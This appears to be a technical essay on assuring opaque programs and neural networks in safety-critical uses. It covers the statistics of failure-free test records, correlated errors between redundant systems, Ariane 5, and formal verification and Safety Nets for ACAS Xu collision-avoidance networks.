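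Lean confirms a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement describes the plant. Suppose a supplier proves that for every heat load Q up to 2,400 kW, the program's flow m satisfies

Q / (4.186 × m) ≤ 10

If someone adds antifreeze, the proof remains valid, but the coolant's specific heat is no longer 4.186 kJ/(kg·K), and the real coolant can warm by more than 10 K.

The formula also fails to rule out a stopped pump. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so that every division has a value. If the program stops the pump, m is 0 and the left-hand side is also 0, which satisfies the limit. Lean would therefore accept a proof that a program is safe even if it stops the pump at full load. The supplier can avoid this by writing the limit as Q ≤ 10 × 4.186 × m, which is false at zero flow for any load above zero. The two versions look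 equivalent, so the engineer needs someone who knows Lean's conventions to read the statement with her.

### When checking is not enough

An engineer who checks every output may avoid tool qualification for the opaque program, but she then depends on the checker. This is usually a good exchange. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* reports that a formal proof for a 1,000-line part of a compiler took 10,000 lines and more than a year of expert work. It also presents a formally verified 14-line checker for sorted lists.

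Even a correct checker can share the system's assumptions. If the cooling program and its checker read the same faulty heat meter, the checker will pass the wrong flow. At Sleipner, a checker that used the same concrete code would have repeated the error in the wall's strength. The engineer should give the checker its own measurements where possible, and have someone other than the system's developers write it from the specification. A second opaque system is a weaker check because it may make the same mistakes.

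Some checks take too long to run before each answer is used. Suppose the controller needs a new flow every tenth of a second, but a detailed simulation of the water inside the machine takes an hour. The engineer can check a table of flows in advance and let the controller use only those that pass. Or she can run a fast check of the main safety limits before each change and simulate a sample of the answers later. Either way, she has to decide what happens when the checker rejects an answer. At a desk she can run the program again, but a working plant needs a safe setting immediately, such as full flow.

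For other questions, nobody knows of a certificate that is always short. Suppose a plant has 40 valves, each open or closed, and a program reports a combination that would cut off the cooling. The engineer can trace the pipes and confirm it. But if the program reports that no such combination exists, she has to rule out all 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Many programs for such problems can write a logical proof that covers every case, but the proof may be too long to check. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because engineers usually want to show that no dangerous case exists.

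Researchers sometimes find better certificates. An engineer may want to know whether a water network will stay connected if any two junctions fail. Fast programs for this question have existed since the 1970s, but McConnell and colleagues knew of no equally fast program that supplied a certificate. Neumann and colleagues later developed one. McConnell and colleagues also proved that every deterministic program can be made to produce certificates with little loss of speed, but their method requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which the owner of an opaque system doesn't have.

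Certificates don't help when the answer is a prediction that no equation can check. If a neural network predicts from a pump's sound that its bearings will last another month, the only direct check is to stop the plant and inspect them, which the owner bought the network to avoid. If the engineer leaves the pump running, she has to rely on how often the network's earlier predictions were right.

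## How far a record of correct answers can be trusted

If a neural network predicts from the sound of pumps which bearings are about to fail, its owner can at least count how often it was right. Suppose mechanics have opened 300 pumps and the network was right about every one. That record doesn't rule out an error rate of one pump in 200, because a network with that error rate would have a 22% chance of getting all 300 right.

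### The arithmetic of a clean record

Let p be the chance that a system gives a wrong answer on one trial. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers commonly look for the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, or 1% for the 300 pumps. If p were above 1%, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. This is not the same as a 95% chance that p is below 1%.

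Engineers can also use the formula in reverse, to find how long a clean record has to be before it supports a given target.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean record | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling loop's trip fails at most once in 200 demands | 600 demands | 4 days, at one test every ten minutes |
| At most 10⁻³ failures per demand | 3,000 demands | 3 weeks at the same pace |
| At most 10⁻⁴ failures per demand | 30,000 demands | 7 months at the same pace |
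| The cooling program, backed by the trip, errs at most 0.02 times a year | 150 years | 150 years at one plant |
| At most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 × 10⁹ hours | 342,000 years on one unit |

Fifty identical plants could collect the cooling program's 150 years of operation in three years if they all ran the same version. A single error lengthens the test to about 4,700 trials for a target of 10⁻³, because the limit rises to about 4.7/n. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites an earlier result that, after the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero, which developers may prefer.

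### Targets beyond the reach of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or an average time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing one unit would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 units they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli, both NASA researchers, thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow testing more than ten units.

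They also examined whether developers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as they repair it. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would meet the target. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would wait about 340,000 years to find it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to much the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after seeing a clean record. A simple version of the reasoning starts with someone who has no opinion, and who treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k correct answers, she should put the chance that the next m are all correct at

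(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

After 3,000 correct answers, the chance that the next 3,001 will all be correct is exactly one half. A system that has made no errors so far therefore has about an even chance of running without error for as long again, but a fleet of aircraft needs to run without error for far longer than any test. Littlewood and Strigini thought the problem was a shortage of evidence, which better statistics could not fix. Adding a developer's good record on similar products would help, but not dramatically.

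One solution is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, a figure that 30,000 tests without a failure can support. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* also starts from the observation that prior testing cannot show a low enough failure rate for critical systems such as avionics.

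Many later writers took 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ as the limit of what anyone can show about software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, deny having set any such limit. What engineers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Meanwhile, reliability targets have become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B twenty years before. Regulators still receive expensive analyses in support of very low accident rates, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims,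 and the regulators' plight*, calls these analyses "so often wrong".

### Starting from other evidence

An assessor usually has some relevant knowledge before testing, such as how carefully the developers worked or how a similar program performed elsewhere. Bayesian inference lets her express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the different values of p, and then update it with the test results. But her conclusion may come mostly from the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference tries to prevent this by asking her to state only the few beliefs she can justify, then using the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

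Suppose the evidence justifies a 50% belief that a program has no faults at all, and she has no view on how bad it is otherwise. It has just answered k demands correctly. If q is the chance that a faulty version would have got this far, the chance that the next k answers are also correct is

(0.5 + 0.5q²) / (0.5 + 0.5q)

Suppose a program has answered one question correctly, and let q be the chance that a faulty version answers any given question correctly. A faulty version would almost certainly have failed the first question if q is near 0, and will almost never fail if q is near 1, so the chance that the next answer is correct is lowest somewhere in between. For someone who began with no opinion, and so put the chance that the program was faultless at about 50%, that lowest value is 83%, at q = 0.41. For someone who began 90% sure that it was faultless, the lowest value is 97%.

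This is a real gain, but it depends on the belief in faultlessness. Salako and Muhammad note that when an assessor has only this belief to go on, one observed failure reduces the guaranteed figure to zero. Reviews and proofs can support the 50% for a readable program, but it is hard to say what could support it for a neural network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a perfect model of a real-world task seems unlikely because people find failures in machine-learning models so easily.

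Without that belief, a cautious assessor may need many more tests. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many demands a system must handle without failure to justify a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. An assessor who treats all values of p as equally likely needs 4,602. If she keeps only a rough outline of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, she may need 46,861. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. The shorter tests are enough only if she can justify the details of her prior, and having no opinion about p is a poor justification for treating all its values as equally likely.

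### Faster tests

A computer can often run through test cases faster than the plant would produce them. Butler and Finelli show that this helps when the system receives inputs slowly. If it receives one input an hour and a tester can run ten a second, their testing time of 1.14 million years falls to 32 years. A flight-control system already handles ten or more inputs a second, and a tester can't run cases much faster than that.

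The cooling program is well suited to this kind of testing. If the heat load changes once an hour, 150 years of running involves 1.3 million loads, which can be simulated in a day and a half at ten loads a second. If no trip backed up the program, the test would have to cover 30,000 years of running, which would take about ten months at the same rate. A simple checker can compare every flow with the heat balance.

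Cheap computing does almost nothing to speed up testing of the bearing network, because a mechanic has to open a pump to check each answer. Butler and Finelli warn that deciding whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the doubt then shifts to whether the test software and its source of correct answers can be trusted.

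### A statistical certificate for black boxes

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a way to certify AI systems without looking inside them. Levy and Perl object that laws such as the EU AI Act demand safety without specifying how often a system may fail or how to measure it. Under their scheme, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests the system against both.

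The test uses two existing programs, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from the same category and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can differ from the true one. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

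RoMA doesn't require the developer to reveal the network's weights. On small collision-avoidance networks, where exact calculation is possible, it came within 1% of the true figure in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Its weak point is the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the centre, and a sample of a thousand scores seldom reaches beyond four. Testing whether the scores fit a bell curve therefore gives very little evidence about probabilities that small. Levy and Perl concede that sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic errors and so lead to an unsafe system being certified. They also report that the scores of language models given text with typing errors often fail the bell-curve test. RoMA's estimates for such text were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, which is impressive,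 but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

The margin of error is a problem too. For a margin t and a chance α of being wrong, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

samples. With t = 0.01 and 99% confidence, n is about 23,000. With t = 10⁻⁹ it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73,000 years at a million samples a second. A plain pass-or-fail test with no failures would need only 4.6 billion trials for the same claim, because Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the fact that failures are rare.

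The certificate also covers less than its name suggests. The method starts from inputs the network gets right, so missing a pedestrian in a clear, undisturbed photograph does not count against the network. Nor does it cover deliberate attacks, unfamiliar inputs, fairness or explanation. Levy and Perl set a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for their worked example, an emergency braking system, but report no measured failure rate. They would also compare that hourly limit with a failure rate per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so 10⁻⁹ per image could mean about 10⁻⁴ per hour. Requiring an authority to publish δ before the test is a good idea whatever the method. The measurements seem useful for comparing networks or supporting modest targets, but they do not support a target as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

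### Conditions of testing and conditions of use

All these calculations assume that the trials come from the same conditions as the system's future use. The definition of failure probability makes this plain. Bensalem and colleagues write it as

failure probability = sum of Op(x) over every input x that the system gets wrong

where Op(x) is the chance that x comes up in use. A cooling program with a bad entry at 2.05 MW may run for a year without trouble at a plant that spends one hour in 10,000 near that load. If another plant sits at 2.05 MW for four hours every afternoon, the program will be wrong a sixth of the time. The first plant's record is honest, but it is no use to the second. (A network that adds numbers could hide its errors in the same way, in rare sums with long carries.) For this reason, *CUBICS* (2026) models a separate failure probability for each kind of situation instead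 of one overall rate. Only when an engineer can test every possible input does the mix stop mattering.

Repeated trials under similar conditions are also weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose an engineer runs 100 tests a day for 30 days, but the load hardly changes within a day. Her 3,000 results amount to something closer to 30 independent trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is nearer 10% than 0.1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if an assessor has little evidence before testing begins, further tests without failure can make her less confident. This is probably because she cannot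 rule out that the system's successes come in long streaks, and a longer run without failure looks more like a single streak.

The record must also be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and four errors: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log shows only the number of errors, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when she tries to use it cautiously. A cooling log that lists "wrong flow" without showing whether the flow was too high or too low has the same gap.

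Acting on an answer can also destroy the evidence of whether it was correct. If the car brakes and no collision follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether it needed to brake. If a mechanic replaces a bearing on the network's advice and throws the old one away without inspecting it, the owner will probably count the advice as correct.

#### Ariane 5 flight 501

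On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software had worked on the smaller Ariane 4. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to an instruction that converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a signed 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. The number was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and had always fitted on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number became too large and the conversion failed.

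The calculation helped align the guidance system before launch and had no use in flight, but the software kept it running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. The programmers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload because they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

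Ariane 5 carried two guidance units, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. The designers had assumed that a unit would fail only through a random hardware fault, so the software shut down its unit after an error to let the other take over. The reserve unit failed first, and the active one failed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

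Even a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have tested the inertial reference units on Ariane 5's trajectory. The inquiry board found that nobody had tested the units with that trajectory before the launch, although a simulation could have exposed the fault.

### A second opaque system as a cross-check

Two identical units share every fault in their software, so an engineer might ask for a second system from a different developer. The usual argument for this multiplies probabilities. If each system is wrong once in 1,000 answers, both should be wrong together once in a million. But the correct formula is

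P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong when A is wrong)

and the last term equals 1 in 1,000 only if the errors are independent. If B also goes wrong on a tenth of the inputs that defeat A, both are wrong once in 10,000 answers, a hundred times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version was run on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that a version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and that the experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. If the versions had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. Separate teams find the same cases difficult,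 and they may misread the same sentence in a specification.

Butler and Finelli show how much the failure rate of a voting system can depend on whether its programs fail independently. If three programs vote, each errs once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour at one run a second. Without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. Even a long trial may not show whether failures are independent. Suppose each program fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and two fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a thousand times more often than independence predicts. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure.

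An engineer can use the 3/n rule to work out how much adding a second system, B, to system A lowers the failure rate she can claim. Suppose A has made 30 known errors, and B gives the right answer in all 30 cases. If those cases are typical of A's errors, the 95% upper limit on B's failure rate among them is about 10%. If A errs once in 1,000 answers, she can claim that both fail together no more than about once in 10,000. To claim once in a million, she would need 3,000 of A's errors, and collecting them would take three million trials. Three million trials without a joint failure would establish the same limit directly, so multiplying the two rates does not reduce the number of trials she needs.

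Language models' errors don't look independent either. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Both results come from benchmarks, and networks that control pumps might behave differently.

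Suppose an engineer asks two models a question with four options and accepts the answer when they agree. Each model is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors were independent and random, she would accept a wrong answer about once in 30,000 questions. If the second model is wrong on 30% of the questions the first gets wrong, and they choose the same option 60% of the time when both are wrong, she would accept a wrong answer about once in 560 questions.

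Such a check is still useful for catching errors, because the second model would disagree with the first on 82% of the first one's errors. But when the two agree, that is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct than the multiplication suggests.

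## Proving what a neural network will do

A proof about a neural network can cover every input in a range, including values missing from the test record, such as a load of 2.05 MW. Much of the research on such proofs has used small networks that compute collision-avoidance advice for aircraft.

### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems that give last-resort advice when two aircraft are about to come too close. ACAS Xa advises airline pilots to climb or descend, and its designers intend it to replace the current system, TCAS II, which often raises false alarms. ACAS Xu is for drones and can also order turns. Its horizontal part issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (carry on), weak left or weak right (turn at 1.5° per second), and strong left or strong right (turn at 3° per second).

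An optimisation program, rather than an engineer, worked out how to choose among the advisories. The designers described how an encounter can develop from one moment to the next and with what probability, and set penalties for collisions and needless alerts. The program then calculated a score for each advisory in each situation. On board, the system looks up the current situation in the resulting table and issues the advisory with the highest score.

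The table is huge because seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a grid of 120 million situations with five scores each. At four bytes per score, the table takes up 2.4 GB, even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180. Certified aircraft computers could not hold it, and older ones would need something under about 120 MB.

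Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to imitate the table. The best and second-best scores are often close together, so a small error in a score can change the advisory. With ordinary training, the network kept only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. When the researchers put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the order of the scores, the share rose to 90–94%. In simulations of millions of encounters, their network did better than the table on most measures of safety and operation, and slightly worse on one. The researchers think their network did better because it smooths out the jumps between grid points.

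The table gives developers a complete specification, which most learned systems lack. They can check the network against the right answer in every situation on the grid. The heat balance provides the same kind of check for the cooling program, but nobody has a table of every sound a pump can make and the bearing condition each sound indicates.

A network that agrees with the table will not prevent every collision, because no advisory can help two aircraft that are already head-on and too close to manoeuvre. The simulations suggest that some of the network's departures from the table are improvements, which a developer loses if she treats every disagreement as an error. That loss seems acceptable for certification, because she can demonstrate agreement with the table but would have to argue for each improvement separately.

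### Bounding the output of two neurons

To verify a network, an engineer states a property that should hold for every input in some region. A program called a verifier then either searches for an input that violates the property or calculates limits on the output that rule out a violation.

In the most common design of network, known as ReLU, each neuron passes on its weighted sum if that is positive and passes on 0 otherwise. Suppose a network with two such neurons sets the flow in the cooling loop, where x is the heat load in megawatts:

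h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

flow = 30h₁ − 5h₂

At 2.0 MW the network gives 60 − 5 = 55 kg/s, which is more than the 47.8 kg/s required. In general the loop needs 23.9 kg/s per megawatt, so the engineer wants to prove that the spare flow, which is the flow minus 23.9x, is never negative between 0 and 2.4 MW. In that range x equals h₁, so

spare flow = 6.1h₁ − 5h₂

The simplest verifiers use interval bounds. They calculate the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, then use those limits to calculate the limits for the next layer. Over the whole range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2.4 and h₂ between 0 and 1.4. The worst combination is 6.1 × 0 − 5 × 1.4 = −7, so the verifier cannot rule out a shortfall of 7 kg/s.

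No load produces that combination, because the first neuron gives 0 only when the machine is off and the second gives 1.4 only at full load. Interval bounds leave out the fact that both neurons depend on the same load, so they can make the range of possible outputs look much wider than it is. The verifier can reduce this error by splitting the range of loads in half and calculating new bounds for each half.

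| Load (MW) | h₁ | h₂ | Spare flow is at least (kg/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.4 | 0 to 2.4 | 0 to 1.4 | −7.0 | Undecided, so cut in half |
| 1.2 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.3 | Proved |
| 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 | −1.0 | Undecided, so cut in half |
| 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 2.7 | Proved |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Proved |

Five short calculations cover every load in the operating domain, including 2.05 MW. The engineer needs the network's weights to do them, but she doesn't need to understand why the weights have those values.

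If training had produced a weight of −12 instead of −5, the property would be false. At 2.4 MW the network would give 55.2 kg/s when the loop needs 57.4, and the water would warm by 10.4 K. A verifier that found this load would report it as a counterexample, and the engineer could confirm it by running the network once. When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, she depends on its soundness, meaning that any property it reports as true is true.

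A verifier can also avoid the overestimate by checking the cases where each neuron is on or off separately. Below 1 MW the second neuron is off and the spare flow is 6.1x. Above 1 MW it is on and the spare flow is 6.1x − 5(x − 1) = 1.1x + 5. Neither expression is negative in the operating domain, so checking these two cases settles the question exactly. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

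### From Reluplex to the present tools

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this exact approach to collision avoidance. It examined 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Since each neuron can be on or off, one network could have 2³⁰⁰ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The paper's program, also called Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving linear problems. It lets neurons violate the ReLU rule temporarily while it searches for a solution, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when repairs fail. Many neurons never need splitting. Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

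With Reluplex, the researchers could prove, for example, that a network always gives "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never gives it when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 study by the German Aerospace Center, counts ten such properties. A network could satisfy all ten and still advise a left turn where the table has a right turn, in any situation the ten properties do not cover.

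Reluplex also slows down exponentially as networks grow. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Newer verifiers combine quick bounds with splitting, much as in the two-neuron example, but they use tighter bounds and run on graphics processors. Since 2020 their developers have compared them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, alongside networks that classify images.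 A correct result earns 10 points, giving up earns none and a wrong result loses 150.

Despite this progress, Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The German study cites a comparison of tools on collision-avoidance networks, in which no tool could both settle every question and handle large networks.

Faster tools would not help much with the network that diagnoses pumps from their sound. An engineer could use a verifier to prove the network's robustness, meaning that a little added noise never changes the answer "healthy" for a given recording. That proof would be useful if the pump were healthy, but if its bearing were about to fail, it would show only that the network gives the same wrong answer for every similar recording. To prove that the answer is right, the engineer would need a specification that links sounds to the state of the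 bearing, and people use a learned network for this job because they do not have one.

### Safety Nets

If a complete table of the right answers exists, developers don't need to prove that the network is always right. They can find the cases where it is wrong and store the right answers for those. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) proposed this for ACAS Xu, and such a design is now called a Safety Net.

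For the cooling loop, the full table might have 25 entries, listing the correct flow every 0.1 MW from 0 to 2.4 MW. The developer runs the network on all 25 loads. If it is wrong only at 1.3 MW, she puts that load and its correct flow, 31.1 kg/s, into a small table of corrections. In operation, the controller checks the corrections first and runs the network only if the load is not there. A less accurate network needs more corrections, which take up more memory, but the combined system still matches the full table.

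The German researchers built Safety Nets for HCAS, which orders turns, and VCAS, which orders climbs and descents. Both are simplified, open-source systems based on early prototypes of ACAS X. The researchers trained five networks for each of 120 combinations of activation function (the rule, such as ReLU, that each neuron applies to its sum), number of layers, neurons per layer and output format. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons did best, and plain ReLU did better than two newer alternatives. Networks that learned only which advisory scored best generally needed fewer corrections than networks that learned all the scores.

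Each network was trained and tested on the same data. The grid contains every input that the network will ever receive, so the network only needs to memorise its training examples. Testing on the training data would usually be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise those examples and fail on new ones.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, with five hidden layers of 100 neurons |
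| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from 4 GiB | About 860-fold | About 18-fold |

Both systems would fit in the memory of a current flight management computer, which is 512 MB according to the study. Both produce an advisory within a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and ACAS X needs only one per second. EASA wants a limit on how far performance may fall on new inputs. Here that limit is zero, because the developers check every grid point and so no input on the grid is new.

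The reductions look less impressive against a fairer comparison. The 4 GiB figure is for a full ACAS X table, which covers far more situations than HCAS or VCAS and stores every score. A plain table storing only the winning advisory for each grid point, at one byte each, would need 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, in both cases less than the Safety Nets as built. The study notes that the corrections in VCAS take about 280 bytes per entry where 17 would do, and estimates that a compact version of VCAS would need 20 MiB, which is less than the plain table. For HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the plain table.

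It is unknown whether compression would work well enough on a full-size system, where it would really matter. The study estimates about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of ACAS Xu, compared with 53,792 for each part of HCAS. With 40 parts, a plain table would take up 48 GB. If the networks still disagreed with the table on 0.35% of the points, the corrections would take up about 2.2 GB even at 13 bytes each, more than four times the memory available. Larger networks might do better, or the richer table might be harder to learn. The study describes its result as a demonstration of the method and warns against reading it as a size estimate for certified ACAS X.

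### What "100% correct" covers

The study claims that its Safety Nets give "100% correct outputs across the entire discretized input space". This claim covers only the points on a grid, and a real aircraft is almost never exactly on one. The Safety Net moves each measured situation to the nearest grid point before it consults the corrections or the network. The network never receives an input from between the grid points, so any odd answers it would give there can do no harm.

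The rounding itself can still do harm. In the cooling loop, the controller would round a load of 2.04 MW down to 2.0 and set 47.8 kg/s, and the water would warm by 10.2 K. The table and the network both give the correct flow for 2.0 MW, but the machine is running at 2.04 MW. An engineer could fix this by always rounding the load up, but for two aircraft no rounding direction is always safe.

HCAS divides the direction of the other aircraft into steps of 9°. At a distance of 5,000 feet, one step is about 785 feet sideways, so the nearest grid point can misplace the other aircraft by almost 400 feet. The steps in distance grow from 25 feet at close range to 8,000 feet at the far end. Whether this rounding is acceptable depends on the table's design, and sources differ on how the original system used its table. Julian and colleagues say it took the nearest grid point. According to the German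 study, it blended the scores of neighbouring points, and the study's own rounding is a deliberate departure from that. If Julian and colleagues are right, a Safety Net with the same grid also gives the table's advisory between grid points.

There is another difference that the figure of 100% does not show. Aircraft sensors are imperfect, so ACAS Xu considers several possible situations, gives each a weight and adds up the weighted scores. Suppose the other aircraft is at A with weight 0.6 or at B with weight 0.4:

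| | Score at A | Score at B | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Turn left | 9 | 9 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9 |

The full table gives "turn left", because carrying on would be slightly better at A but far worse at B. The German Safety Nets store only the best-scoring advice at each point, so they could give only "clear of conflict" for A and "turn left" for B. Combining those two answers with the same weights would give "clear of conflict". ACAS Xu can also use the scores to combine the advice about several aircraft. The study argues that discarding the scores changes nothing at the grid points, which is true when there is only one other aircraft and the system knows exactly where it is.

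For the 2021 version of the Safety Net, the developers also checked the space between grid points. They divided the range of situations into boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, a verifier bounded the network's outputs and checked whether every advisory the network could give inside the box was consistent with the table. The developers first used a fast bounding tool called DeepPoly, then passed the boxes it could not resolve to Reluplex and a similar program. They added any box that still failed to the corrections.

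This gives a guarantee over continuous regions, but the developers obtained it only for a small part of the problem, in which each aircraft flies at a single fixed speed and the two are already too close in height. Even that part required 304,000 boxes. The proof is also looser where the table's advice changes. If the table gives "clear of conflict" at one corner of a box and "strong left" at another, the network may give either one anywhere in the box.

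Checking every grid point seems more practical for a first certified system. A regulator can repeat the check without trusting a verifier, and the check scales to more situations. But someone has to show separately that the grid is fine enough, for example by simulating encounters that fall halfway between its points. The box method would make that unnecessary only if it covered all speeds and heights.

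### The network on paper and the network on board

Most verifiers prove properties of an idealized network that calculates with exact numbers, not of the deployed network, which rounds them. Szász and colleagues therefore call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the idealized network, and practically sound if they also hold for the network as it actually runs.

In the two-neuron proof, the guaranteed spare flow near zero load is exactly 0, so a rounding error in the last digit could make it negative. An error that small is harmless for a pump, but in a collision-avoidance network it could determine which of two nearly tied advisories the network gives.

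In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that such failures can be found deliberately. They trained image classifiers to resist small changes to a picture. According to a verifier, no change below a set size could alter the network's answer for certain pictures. But they found changes within that limit that made the running network classify those pictures differently. They needed separate examples for each way of performing the same calculation, because each rounds differently. They also note that other researchers had seen Reluplex occasionally give wrong results on large sets of problems, because it too used floating-point arithmetic to save time.

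None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested was practically sound, but their theoretical results are more encouraging for a small controller. Interval bounds hold for the running network if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding and order of operations. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, the bounds are not guaranteed to hold. An engineer who wants a proof to apply to the running network should therefore choose hardware that always adds in a known order, even if it is slower.

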